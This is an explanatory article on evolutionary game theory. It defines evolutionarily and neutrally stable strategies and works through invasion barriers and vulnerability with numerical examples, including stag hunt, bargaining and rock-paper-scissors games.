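# Neutral and evolutionary stability of conventions: when a few experimenters can move a population

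## What does it mean for an equilibrium to be a convention?

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members play the same game repeatedly and gradually adopt whichever strategies do better. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain conflicts between animals. Economists and philosophers have since applied it to conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on, what they accept as money, and what they use words to mean. Such a convention lasts because each person does best to follow it as long as the others do, which is roughly what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium. It may still be fragile, because a small group may try something else and do as well as everyone else, or better. Evolutionary stability and neutral stability are the two standard conditions for a convention to survive such a group, and each adds a requirement to Nash equilibrium.

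### Games, payoffs and best replies

A two-player game lists the strategies open to each player and the payoff that each receives for every pair of choices. Payoffs are numbers, and they can stand for money, satisfaction or, in biology, expected offspring. In a symmetric game both players choose from the same list, and a player's payoff depends only on the two choices, not on which seat the player occupies. A single table of one player's payoffs then describes the whole game. Take this one:

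| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Player chooses B** | 2 | 3 |

A could be a joint venture that earns the most if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise, and B a modest trade that earns slightly more when the partner practises it too. Games roughly like this are called stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, gives a version about workers in a team whose output depends on whoever works least. A worker's payoff from high effort is 5 if all the others also work hard and 0 otherwise, while the payoff from low effort is 3 either way.

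A and B are pure strategies. A player who uses a mixed strategy leaves the choice to chance, with fixed probabilities: A six times in ten, say. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff of strategy x against strategy y. For pure strategies the table gives it directly, so u(B, A) = 2. For mixed ones it is the average over all the pairs of choices that can come up,

u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ u(i, j),

where xᵢ is the probability of pure strategy i under x, and yⱼ that of j under y. Someone who tosses a fair coin between A and B, against a partner who plays A, earns ½ · 4 + ½ · 2 = 3.

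A best reply to y is a strategy that earns at least as much against y as any other strategy does. Two players are in a Nash equilibrium when each plays a best reply to the other, an idea that goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). In a symmetric equilibrium both players use the same strategy x, so x must be a best reply to itself, which means u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every strategy y, where u(y, x) is the payoff to y against x. If x earns strictly more against x than every other strategy does, it is the only best reply to itself, and the equilibrium is strict.

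The example has two strict equilibria. If a player's partner plays A, the player earns 4 by playing A and only 2 by playing B. If the partner plays B, the player earns 3 by playing B and nothing by playing A. Everyone would be better off in the A equilibrium, but a player whose partner plays B still does best by playing B.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. A player has no reason to randomise between A and B unless both earn the same. If the partner plays A with probability p, then A earns 4p and B earns 2p + 3(1 − p), so both earn 2.4 when p = 0.6. This is less than the payoff at either strict equilibrium, because the partners choose differently in 48% of their meetings. Every other mixture of A and B also earns 2.4 against the 60:40 mixture. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, the record of a Nobel seminar, the economist John Harsanyi said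 that in general each player at a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many alternative best replies, which makes such equilibria "potentially unstable".

### Nash's "mass action"

On the usual reading of these definitions, two perfectly rational players who know the whole game meet once, which makes it hard to say where their expectations come from. In the example, one player may choose A, expecting A, while the other chooses B, expecting B. Each choice is sensible given the player's belief, but the one who chose A gets nothing. Mailath reviews the usual explanations for how expectations come to match, including a prior agreement and a solution obvious to everyone, and finds learning from experience the least problematic.

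Nash himself gave a reading of this kind, the "mass action" interpretation, in his 1950 doctoral thesis. He never published those pages, so few people knew of it for decades. Kuhn and colleagues reproduce the key passages. Nash drops the assumption that participants know the structure of the game or can reason their way through it. They only gather evidence about how well the various pure strategies do. Each position in the game has its own population of participants, and each playing of the game matches one participant drawn at random from each population. Every pure strategy has a stable average frequency. Participants in different positions do not collude, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies. Participants learn from experience what each pure strategy earns on average, and then use only those that earn the most. The frequencies therefore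 give weight only to optimal strategies, which is exactly what the definition of an equilibrium requires.

Nash's argument is short and good. He showed that if the frequencies are stable, they must form an equilibrium, but not that every equilibrium would be stable if a population reached it.

Later work on symmetric games mostly uses one population instead of several. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, describes the standard setting, a large population whose members keep meeting in random pairs and play a symmetric two-player game at each meeting. If a share p of the population plays A, each member faces a partner who plays A with probability p, which amounts to playing against a mixed strategy. Because the population is large, nobody can shift p alone, and nobody has a motive to sacrifice payoff today to influence the others. But Young (2015),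 in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, notes that in a village or a small profession, a single respected person may be able to move everyone to a new norm fairly quickly.

### From equilibrium to convention

Suppose everyone in such a population plays x, a symmetric equilibrium strategy. A member who tries y instead earns u(y, x), which is at most u(x, x), so nobody gains by switching, and no police or contract is needed to keep people playing x. Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, use "self-enforcing convention" for a symmetric Nash equilibrium that a population reaches by social learning; one of their examples is how pedestrians pass each other on a pavement. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium. Railway gauges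 fit this definition. New South Wales and Victoria long had different gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne had to make a mechanical switch on the way.

Philosophers usually require more of a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) describes the account in David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) as arguably the received view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity is a convention in Lewis's sense only if people conform to it and expect one another to, if each prefers that everyone conform once all but one do, and if some other regularity could have done the same job. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Both A and B in the example can meet these conditions. Even a player of B wants the partner to conform, because the player gets 3 if the partner plays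 B and 2 if the partner plays A. Low effort in Mailath's team is a doubtful case, since a player who chooses it gets 3 whatever the others do.

Several writers find Lewis's conditions too narrow. The economist Robert Sugden points to rules of possession, such as "fight for a thing if you already hold it, otherwise give way". Each person gains by following the rule if others do, yet the holder would be happier still if rivals always gave way. Sugden therefore drops the preference for general conformity and instead requires that a convention be able to resist invasion by people who deviate from it. This is a stability condition, and a population can be at a Nash equilibrium without meeting it. It is clearer to keep the two conditions separate and use the plain sense of evolutionary game theory, in which a convention is a symmetric Nash equilibrium strategy that everyone in a large population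 follows. Whether a given convention resists invasion is then a separate question.

A convention in this plain sense need not be good for anyone, and it need not have an alternative. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows both. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. Weibull observes that a population of cooperators would gradually switch to defection even though this lowers its average payoff, here from 3 to 1.

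Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game is repeated. Suppose the same two players continue to another round with probability δ after each round, so that they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continued cooperation earns each player 3/(1 − δ) on average. A player who defects at once earns 5 now and at most 1 in every later round, for an average total of at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever δ ≥ ½. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium for any δ, so when δ ≥ ½ the repeated game has rival conventions, unlike the single round.

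### Two populations behind one mixture

A mixed equilibrium can describe two different populations. Mailath calls a population monomorphic when every member plays the same strategy. For the 60:40 equilibrium, this means that each member plays A with probability 0.6 at each meeting. In a polymorphic population, 60% of the members always play A and 40% always play B. A stranger cannot tell which population a partner comes from, because the chance of meeting A is 60% in both, and every strategy earns the same average payoff in both. The members' experience differs, however, because in the polymorphic population those who play A get 4 or 0 at each meeting, while those who play B get 3 or 2, even though both groups earn the same on average.

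The difference also affects what counts as a deviation. Among randomisers, a deviation is a departure from the common strategy, and one can ask whether people who always play A do better than people who keep to the mixture. In the polymorphic population nobody plays the mixture, so a disturbance is a change in the shares, and one asks whether learning brings them back to 60:40. Mailath thinks that evolutionary stability is easiest to understand for a population of randomisers, but he considers its reliance on people learning mixed strategies a weakness. Weibull's selection models fit the polymorphic reading because individuals in them play only pure strategies.

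### One deviator and a few

The Nash condition concerns a single deviator, who makes up a negligible share of a large population and meets only followers of the convention. But members of even a small group of deviators sometimes meet one another, and followers sometimes meet them.

At a strict equilibrium, it hardly matters that experimenters sometimes meet one another. If 5% of a population that plays A switch to B, the A players earn 3.8 on average and the B players earn 2.05. The B players gain a little when they meet one another, but much less than they lose against A players.

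When a deviator does as well against the existing population as its members do, whether deviators come out ahead depends on their rare meetings with each other. If everyone in the example randomises, playing A 60% of the time, and 5% of them switch to playing A every time, the overall frequency of A rises to 62%. The experimenters then earn 2.48 and the rest earn 2.44.

In a game that Mailath describes, by contrast, the experimenters fall behind. Traders bargain boldly or cautiously over a gain of 4. Two cautious traders split it evenly, a bold trader takes 3 and leaves a cautious one 1, and two bold traders reach no agreement and earn nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each trader is bold with probability one half and earns 1.5 on average. If 5% of the population then become permanently bold, they earn 1.425 on average, while the rest earn 1.45.

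Both mixtures are symmetric Nash equilibria, and at both a lone deviator earns the same as everyone else. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein, in their contribution to the Nobel seminar, trace the biologists' interest in stability to this kind of case. A mutant that does worse against the prevailing strategy will not spread, but one that plays an alternative best reply may spread by chance. John Maynard Smith and George Price addressed this problem in 1973 by adding a requirement about how the prevailing strategy does against the mutant.

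## How do neutral and evolutionary stability differ?

A convention is evolutionarily stable if any small enough group of experimenters earns less than the incumbents, who keep to the convention. It is neutrally stable if no small enough group earns more. The conditions differ only in that neutral stability also allows experimenters to earn exactly as much as incumbents.

Biologists began with evolutionary stability, the stricter condition. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to explain why animals of the same species usually fight "limited wars" without serious injury. The common explanation was that restraint benefits the species, but they used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, sums up their main conclusion that the stable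 strategy is to fight in a ritualised way but escalate if the opponent does. In a population of such retaliators, a mutant that escalates too readily is more likely to get badly hurt. *Birth of the first ESS* tells the story of an earlier source of the idea, a lost paper by Price known as "Antlers".

Maynard Smith added neutral stability in his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. Some authors call it weak evolutionary stability. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, quote the book's description of evolutionary stability, the stricter condition: once everyone adopts the strategy, "no mutant strategy could invade the population under the influence of natural selection".

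### Two ways to define each condition

Suppose that everyone follows x until a share ε of the population switches to y. Meeting a random member of this post-entry population amounts to playing against the mixed strategy m = (1 − ε)x + εy. The definitions are then:

- x is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy y, u(x, m) > u(y, m) whenever ε is small enough.
- x is a neutrally stable strategy (NSS) if, for every other strategy y, u(x, m) ≥ u(y, m) whenever ε is small enough.

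How small is "small enough" may depend on y.

Stability can also be tested without ε. First, x must be a best reply to itself, as in any symmetric equilibrium. Second, if y is another best reply to x, meaning that u(y, x) = u(x, x), then x must do better against y than y does against itself to be an ESS (u(x, y) > u(y, y)), and at least as well to be an NSS (u(x, y) ≥ u(y, y)). *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022) credits this test to Maynard Smith and Price, and the definition by post-entry payoffs to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker.

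To see that the two forms agree, split each group's average payoff by the kind of partner it meets. Incumbents earn (1 − ε)u(x, x) + εu(x, y), and experimenters earn (1 − ε)u(y, x) + εu(y, y). The incumbents' advantage is the difference:

u(x, m) − u(y, m) = (1 − ε)[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ε[u(x, y) − u(y, y)].

Let a = u(x, x) − u(y, x), which is how much less an experimenter earns than an incumbent when the partner is an incumbent. Let b = u(y, y) − u(x, y), which is how much more an experimenter earns than an incumbent when the partner is an experimenter. The incumbent's advantage is then (1 − ε)a − εb.

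If x is an equilibrium and y is not a best reply to it, then a is positive. The advantage approaches a as ε shrinks, so a small enough group falls behind however well its members do with one another.

If y is an alternative best reply, a is zero and the incumbents' advantage is −εb. The sign of b then determines which group earns more, and the experimenters' share ε affects only the size of the gap. In Mailath's bargaining game, traders who are always bold earn nothing with one another, while an incumbent who is bold half the time earns 0.5 against them, so b = −0.5 and the incumbents earn more. If b is zero, the two groups earn the same whatever the experimenters' share. If b is positive, the experimenters earn more even when they are very rare. This happens at the 60:40 equilibrium of the example with A and B when some people start to play A every time. They earn 4 with one another, while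 someone who still randomises earns 3.2 against them, so b = 0.8.

The proof follows from these cases. If x passes the test for an ESS, every y has either a > 0, or a = 0 and b < 0, and in both cases incumbents earn more than a small enough group. If x fails, some y has either a < 0, or a = 0 and b ≥ 0, and then arbitrarily small groups earn at least as much as the incumbents. For neutral stability, b ≤ 0 replaces b < 0 and b > 0 replaces b ≥ 0, so if x fails, arbitrarily small groups earn strictly more than the incumbents.

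The test covers every possible y, including experimenters who randomise. If experimenters in the bargaining game are bold with probability q, then u(x, y) − u(y, y) = 2(q − ½)², which is positive unless q = ½, so the equal mixture is an ESS. For the 60:40 equilibrium, if experimenters play A with probability q, the same difference is −5(q − 0.6)², so every alternative does better against itself than the equilibrium strategy does against it. Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, calls a fully mixed equilibrium of this kind "definitely evolutionarily unstable".

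Maynard Smith's 1974 paper applies the test to a game with infinitely many strategies. Two animals display for a prize worth v, and the one prepared to continue longer wins. Both lose an amount equal to the time the display lasts. In equilibrium, each animal draws its time limit at random from an exponential distribution with mean v. Every time limit then earns zero on average, so every alternative is a best reply, and stability depends entirely on b. Against experimenters who always stop at time t, the equilibrium strategy earns 2v·exp(−t/v) − v, while the experimenters earn v/2 − t against one another. The incumbents' lead is smallest, at about 0.19v, when t is about 0.69v. Maynard Smith checked only experimenters with a fixed limit, but a complete proof must also cover those who randomise.

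### Invasion barriers

When a and b are both positive, incumbents are ahead of a small group and fall behind a large one. Setting (1 − ε)a − εb to zero gives the share at which they draw level, the invasion barrier:

ε = a/(a + b).

If a is positive and b is zero or negative, experimenters never catch up while any incumbents remain, and the barrier is 1.

Both strict conventions in the example with A and B have barriers below 1. When B players enter a population that plays A, a = 4 − 2 = 2 and b = 3 − 0 = 3, so the barrier is 2/5, or 0.4. If 30% switch to B, they earn 2.3 and the A players earn 2.8. If 50% switch, they earn 2.5 and the A players earn 2. When A players enter a population that plays B, a = 3 and b = 2, so the barrier is 0.6. Both barriers are reached at the same mix, in which 60% play A and 40% play B.

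So A gives higher payoffs, but it takes a larger group to upset B. In coordination games with two strategies, the convention whose barrier exceeds one half is the one that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call risk dominant, meaning that its strategy earns more against a partner equally likely to play either. Both conventions are ESSs, so evolutionary stability does not select between them, but the global form of Milchtaich's own notion of stability does. It requires that if players switch to the alternative one at a time, the switches lower their payoffs on average. With two pure strategies, an equilibrium meets this requirement exactly when it is risk dominant.

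### One barrier for every experiment

The definition of an ESS allows a different barrier for each strategy y, and there are infinitely many mixed strategies. If the barriers came arbitrarily close to zero, the condition would mean little in an actual population. One person in a population of n makes up a share of 1/n, and for any n some strategy would have a barrier below 1/n. The condition would then not guarantee stability against even one person playing that strategy.

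This cannot happen in two-player games with finitely many pure strategies. Every ESS in these games has a uniform invasion barrier, a single positive share below which every kind of experimenter earns less than the incumbents. For convention A it is 0.4. Incumbents earn more than experimenters until 40% of all choices are B, so experimenters who play B with probability r have a barrier of 0.4/r if r exceeds 0.4, and 1 otherwise. The barrier is therefore lowest for experimenters who always play B.

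The general argument is similar. A strategy near x is a mixture of x with some strategy z on the far edge of the range of possible mixtures. Mixing in x can only raise the barrier, so it is enough to check the strategies on the far edge. They form a closed and bounded set, and the barrier of an ESS is positive and varies continuously over it, so it has a smallest value above zero. The result also holds for neutral stability, but the proof is more delicate because the corresponding threshold, which *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) calls a neutrality barrier, can jump as y changes. With more than two players the result can fail. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* cites a four-player game by Milchtaich in which an ESS has no uniform barrier.

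Uniform barriers lead to another way of describing an ESS, as a locally superior strategy. A strategy x is locally superior if it does better against every other nearby strategy than that strategy does against itself: u(x, y) > u(y, y) for every y ≠ x close enough to x. This means that if everyone changed their behaviour a little, someone who returned to x would gain, whereas the definition of an ESS concerns a few people who may change their behaviour a great deal.

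The two conditions are equivalent in these games because the post-entry mixture m is itself a strategy close to x. Its payoff against itself is the population average, (1 − ε)u(x, m) + εu(y, m), so

u(x, m) − u(m, m) = ε[u(x, m) − u(y, m)].

The left side is positive exactly when incumbents earn more than experimenters. A uniform barrier makes this true for all mixtures near x. Replacing the strict inequality with a weak one gives the corresponding description of an NSS, and Milchtaich lists all these equivalences. Local superiority is also called "neighborhood invader strategy" and "neighborhood superior", and Cressman and Apaloo consider it the more useful form for extending the idea to other kinds of games. Proofs about how the population changes over time also use this form.

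### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors can show all three possible results: an ESS, an NSS that is not an ESS, and neither. A player gains w for a win, loses l for a defeat, and gets nothing for a draw, where w and l are both positive.

| | Partner plays rock | Partner plays paper | Partner plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses rock** | 0 | −l | w |
| **Player chooses paper** | w | 0 | −l |
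| **Player chooses scissors** | −l | w | 0 |

No pure strategy is an equilibrium, since each one loses to another. The only symmetric equilibrium is x = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which plays each move a third of the time. Every strategy earns (w − l)/3 against it, so all are best replies and a is always zero. The equal mixture also earns (w − l)/3 against any y, because it wins, loses and draws equally often.

When two experimenters with strategy y = (y₁, y₂, y₃) meet, a decisive round gives them w − l in total, and a draw gives them nothing. Each earns on average (w − l)(y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ + y₁y₃). Since the three probabilities sum to 1, subtracting this from (w − l)/3 gives

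u(x, y) − u(y, y) = ½(w − l)[(y₁ − ⅓)² + (y₂ − ⅓)² + (y₃ − ⅓)²].

The sum of the squares is positive unless y is the equal mixture, so the sign depends only on w − l. If w exceeds l, the equal mixture is an ESS. If w equals l, it is an NSS but not an ESS, because all experimenters tie with the incumbents. If l exceeds w, it is neither.

In rock-paper-scissors, experimenters who favour one move draw with one another more often. This hurts them if a win gains more than a loss takes away, and helps them if it gains less. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) uses a gain of 1 for a win and a loss of 2 for a defeat. People who always play rock then get 0 against one another, while someone who plays each move equally often gets an average of −⅓ against them.

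Cressman and Apaloo vary the payoff of a draw instead, with a win worth 1 and a defeat −1. The equal mixture is an ESS if a draw has a small negative payoff. This is the same result in another form, because adding a constant to all the payoffs can make a draw worth zero, and the gain from a win is then larger than the loss from a defeat.

### Which equilibria qualify, and which games have one

Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, because no other strategy is a best reply to it. Defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. But an ESS need not be strict. The equal mixture in the bargaining game is an ESS that isn't strict, and a pure strategy can be one too. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) gives a game with two strategies in which a player loses 1 if both players choose the first and gets 0 otherwise. Both strategies get 0 against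 the second, so the second is not the only best reply to itself. It is still an ESS, because players who sometimes choose the first strategy can lose when they meet each other, while incumbents always get 0.

An ESS is never weakly dominated. One strategy weakly dominates another if it earns at least as much against every possible partner and more against at least one. If y weakly dominates an equilibrium strategy x, then y earns at least as much against x as x does, so y is also a best reply to x. Since y also earns at least as much against itself as x earns against y, x is not an ESS.

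An NSS, however, can be weakly dominated. Suppose that X and Y both earn 1 against X and against Y, while a third strategy, Z, earns 0 against everyone. Against Z, X earns 0 and Y earns 1. Y weakly dominates X, but X earns less than Y only when someone plays Z. In a population that follows X, nobody plays Z, and people who switch to Y or mix it with X earn the same as the incumbents, so X is neutrally stable. Neutral stability may therefore allow strategies that evolutionary stability excludes because they earn less in situations that do not arise under the convention.

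The two conditions also differ in how many strategies can satisfy them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a game has at most finitely many ESSs, and an ESS that uses every pure strategy is the only one. The second fact follows from the test. If an ESS x uses every pure strategy, every y is a best reply to it, so u(x, y) > u(y, y) for every other y. No other y is then a best reply to itself, so x is the only symmetric equilibrium. A game can, however, have infinitely many neutrally stable strategies. If all the payoffs are the same, for example, every strategy is neutrally stable and none is evolutionarily stable. Neutrally stable strategies can also form sets that are stable as a whole, even when no single member is an ESS.

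Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but it may have no ESS or NSS. An appendix by J. Haigh to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper shows that a game with two pure strategies has an ESS unless the two always earn the same as each other, in which case every strategy is an NSS. A game with three pure strategies may have no ESS. Rock-paper-scissors has an NSS but no ESS when gains equal losses, and it has neither when losses exceed gains, because its only symmetric equilibrium fails both tests. Maynard Smith added that every game he and his colleagues had so far considered a model of a real biological process had at least one ESS. Heller observes that researchers typically use evolutionary stability as a strong requirement and neutral stability as a mild one, but in some games no strategy meets even the mild requirement.

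### Several experiments at once

Both definitions consider one kind of experimenter at a time. Weibull points out that this assumes experiments are rare enough for the population to return to its old state before the next one begins. If two kinds arrive together, incumbents playing an ESS can earn less than one of them. Suppose that in the bargaining game 2% of the population become permanently bold and 4% permanently cautious. The overall share of bold play falls from 50% to 49%. Bold traders then earn 1.53, the incumbents 1.52 and cautious traders 1.51.

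Ghatak and colleagues ask which strategies do strictly better than every kind of experimenter when several kinds enter together in small numbers. They prove that a strategy that can do this against any two kinds can do it against any number, and that it must be pure, which rules out every mixed ESS. The strategy must also be an ESS and earn at least as much against every possible partner as each alternative best reply does. The mixed ESS fails only mildly in the bargaining game, where an increase in the number of bold traders would bring the overall frequency of boldness back towards one half.

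## Why can a few best-replying experimenters invade a convention that is not neutrally stable?

Heller and Kuzmics consider neutral stability arguably necessary for an equilibrium to be a stable convention. Suppose convention x is a symmetric equilibrium but is not neutrally stable. Then some alternative best reply y earns more against itself than x earns against it (u(y, x) = u(x, x), but u(y, y) > u(x, y)). If a few people switch to y, they earn the same against incumbents as incumbents earn against each other. But when they meet each other, they earn more than an incumbent who meets one of them, so they do better on average. If learning is payoff-monotone, meaning that strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, their share rises and the population moves away from x.

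The comparison of payoffs follows from the definitions alone. The claim that the experimenters' share then rises also depends on the assumption about learning, which does not specify how fast the better strategy spreads.

### No critical mass

When y is an alternative best reply, the incumbents' advantage of (1 − ε)a − εb reduces to −εb, because a is zero. The experimenters therefore lead by

ε[u(y, y) − u(x, y)] = εb.

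Since ε is positive, the lead has the same sign as b whatever share of the population the experimenters make up.

*Evolutionary Stability Criteria*, a chapter of Weibull's textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995), shows this by graphing the gap between the two groups' payoffs against ε, the experimenters' share of the population. The graph is a straight line. At a strict convention, the incumbents earn more when ε is near zero, and the line may cross zero at a larger ε, the invasion barrier. When y is an alternative best reply, the line starts at zero and never returns there unless it is flat.

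In a population that contains only x and y, the experimenters therefore earn more than the incumbents from first entry to takeover, and the gap grows as they spread. They need no critical mass, whereas people who try to replace convention A with B must first make up 40% of the population. The incumbents here also have a reason to join the experimenters, while at an evolutionarily stable convention, according to the chapter, the experimenters have a reason to return to the old strategy.

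In the coordination game's mixed equilibrium, everyone plays A with probability 0.6. A group that switches to always playing A can invade it, and so can a group that switches to always playing B. The table gives the average payoffs in each case.

| Experimenters' share | A players | Incumbents facing A players | B players | Incumbents facing B players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.416 | 2.408 | 2.406 | 2.388 |
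| 10% | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.28 |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.12 | 2.94 | 1.32 |

The A players lead by 0.8ε and the B players by 1.8ε. A player gains 4 − 2 = 2 by matching a partner who plays A and 3 − 0 = 3 by matching one who plays B, so the leads are 2²/(2 + 3) and 3²/(2 + 3), each times ε. The same formula gives a positive lead in every coordination game with two strategies, so the mixed equilibrium of such a game is never neutrally stable.

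B players have a larger lead over incumbents than A players do, but the population ends up earning more if A spreads (4) than if B spreads (3). B's lead is larger because incumbents do badly against B players. The incumbents' payoff falls from 2.4 towards 1.2 as B spreads, whereas it rises as A spreads.

### Vulnerability

Heller defines a strategy x as vulnerable to y if y earns at least as much as x against both x and y, and more against one of them. Equivalently, y earns more than x in every mix of the two. In a mix where a share ε plays y, y's lead over x is the weighted average of its lead against x and its lead against y, with weights 1 − ε and ε. If neither lead is negative and at least one is positive, the average is positive for every ε between 0 and 1. If one lead were negative, y would earn less than x in mixes where almost everyone plays the strategy against which y does worse.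 If both were zero, y would only tie with x.

A symmetric equilibrium x is vulnerable to some strategy exactly when it is not neutrally stable. If x is not neutrally stable, some best reply y ties with x against x and does better than x against y, so x is vulnerable to y. Conversely, if x is vulnerable to some y, then y earns at least as much against x as x does. It cannot earn more, because x is a best reply to itself, so the two tie against x. Vulnerability requires y to do strictly better than x against either x or y, so y must earn more against itself than x earns against y. Therefore x is not neutrally stable.

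A strategy x that is not an equilibrium is also vulnerable if people can randomise. Some other strategy y earns more against x than x does, so experimenters who play x most of the time and y occasionally will earn more than incumbents do, whether they are matched with an incumbent or another experimenter.

Heller concludes that a small group playing y will take over a population that plays x under any process in which more successful strategies become more frequent. This holds if nobody plays a third strategy. But y may be no more secure than x was. Weibull's chapter illustrates this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which players get 1 for a win or a draw and 0 for a defeat. If everyone plays rock, everyone earns 1 and no other choice earns more, so rock is an equilibrium. Paper earns 1 against both rock and itself, while rock earns 0 against paper. Paper can therefore invade rock,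 and likewise scissors can invade paper and rock can invade scissors.

A neutrally stable convention is not vulnerable to any single strategy, but it may still fall to two in succession. This can happen if a strategy that only ties with the convention spreads first and makes it possible for the second to invade. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) analyses this possibility.

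### Who are the experimenters?

Biological mutations are random, so a stable strategy has to withstand all of them. People and firms often choose their experiments, and they may think ahead. Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, therefore considers only experimenters who are "satisfied with their entry", meaning that their strategy is a best reply to the population after they enter, themselves included. Heller and Kuzmics require only that the strategy be a best reply to the incumbents.

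Swinkels gives two reasons for the restriction. One is that the strategy that upsets a convention may itself be very unstable. Weibull's 2012 lecture at the Toulouse School of Economics gives an example, a Prisoner's Dilemma that either player can decline. If either declines, both get 2. If both accept, they get 4 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 4, say 5, and the cooperator gets 0.

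Declining is an equilibrium because accepting makes no difference when everyone else declines, but it is not neutrally stable. Experimenters who accept and cooperate get 2 when they meet incumbents and 4 when they meet each other, so if they are a share ε of the population, they earn 2ε more than incumbents on average. Each of them would earn even more by defecting. At a share of 1%, they average 2.02, while someone who accepted and defected would average 2.03. Swinkels's test therefore excludes them, because they are not playing a best reply to the population after they enter. It also excludes a group that accepts and defects, whose members get 1 with each other and would do better to decline.

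The other reason is that the upsetting strategy may differ from the convention only in ways that don't affect play. Someone who declines the game may have planned to cooperate in it or to defect. While everyone declines, the plan never matters, so changing it doesn't lower the person's payoff. Swinkels avoids counting this as an invasion by testing sets of equilibria. A set passes if small groups of best-replying entrants cannot move the population out of it. In Weibull's example, the strategies of declining, whatever the plan, form such a set.

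Neutral stability and robustness to Swinkels's entrants overlap, but neither implies the other. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails both. Once 1% of the population have switched to A, A earns 2.416 and B earns 2.396, so those who switched are playing a best reply. The same would be true if they had switched to B. If all payoffs in a game are equal, every strategy is neutrally stable, but none is robust to Swinkels's entrants, because any strategy they choose is a best reply.

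The reverse happens in rock-paper-scissors when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. The equal mixture is not neutrally stable there, since a group that always plays rock does better than the rest of the population. But its members would do even better by playing paper. All strategies earn the same payoff against the equal mixture, so entrants have no reason to switch only if their strategy is a best reply to itself. Only the equal mixture is a best reply to itself, so it passes Swinkels's test.

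Swinkels's test ignores many experimenters but is still demanding. According to Weibull's chapter, every ESS passes it, and every strategy that passes is a symmetric equilibrium. Swinkels proved the stronger result that every such strategy is also a proper equilibrium, one that survives small mistakes if more harmful mistakes are much rarer than less harmful ones. Swinkels's sets also withstand the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, and they do not depend on whether a game lists the same strategy twice under different names. In almost all two-player games with sequential moves, they lead to payoffs that a proper equilibrium could also produce.

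The appropriate test depends on how experiments begin. Swinkels's entrants have to foresee the population that their own entry creates, which is a demanding assumption when the payoffs being compared are 2.02 and 2.03. The experimenters in Heller and Kuzmics's argument don't need this foresight. They may have tried something that did no worse against the incumbents, and they may keep doing it because it works slightly better than the old practice. But their success may be brief if they quickly notice that a third strategy would do even better.

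### How the experimenters depend on one another

Experimenters gain very little at first because their lead in payoff is proportional to their share of the population. If 0.1% of the population switch from the 60:40 mixture to A, they lead by 0.0008, when the payoff is about 2.4. An A player gets 4 or 0 at each meeting, so one person would need about six million meetings before the typical error in their average payoff was as small as the lead. If 5% switch, about 2,400 meetings are enough. People can also learn from one another's results, but a small group's success may still be hard to see.

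A small penalty for departing from the usual practice can cancel the lead. If the penalty is 0.02 per meeting, the A players earn less than the incumbents until they make up 2.5% of the population, so the convention has a low invasion barrier against them. The lead is also smaller when experimenters switch to y in only half of their meetings. They are still playing an alternative best reply, but a group of them has only a quarter of the lead.

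The calculation also assumes that all experimenters play the same strategy. If a second group, with share ζ, plays z, the lead of those who play y becomes

ε[u(y, y) − u(x, y)] + ζ[u(y, z) − u(x, z)].

This expansion, which Ghatak and colleagues use in their proofs, also shows how one group of experimenters can remove another's advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that players can decline, those who accept and cooperate lead by 2ε when they are the only experimenters. If a share ζ of the population accepts and defects, the lead falls to 2ε − 2ζ, so an equal number of defectors eliminates it.

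At the 60:40 equilibrium, the effects of experimenters who switch to different actions may cancel out. If 3% of the population switch to A and 2% to B, the overall frequency of A stays at 60% and everyone earns 2.4. The balance must be exact, however. If 2% switch to each, the B players earn 0.012 more than the incumbents and the A players earn 0.008 less. Several groups together have the same effect on everyone's payoffs as one group playing their average strategy. If that average strategy earns more than the incumbents, at least one of the groups must also earn more, though perhaps not the group that began the experiment. Heller, like Weibull, avoids these complications by assuming that experiments are infrequent.

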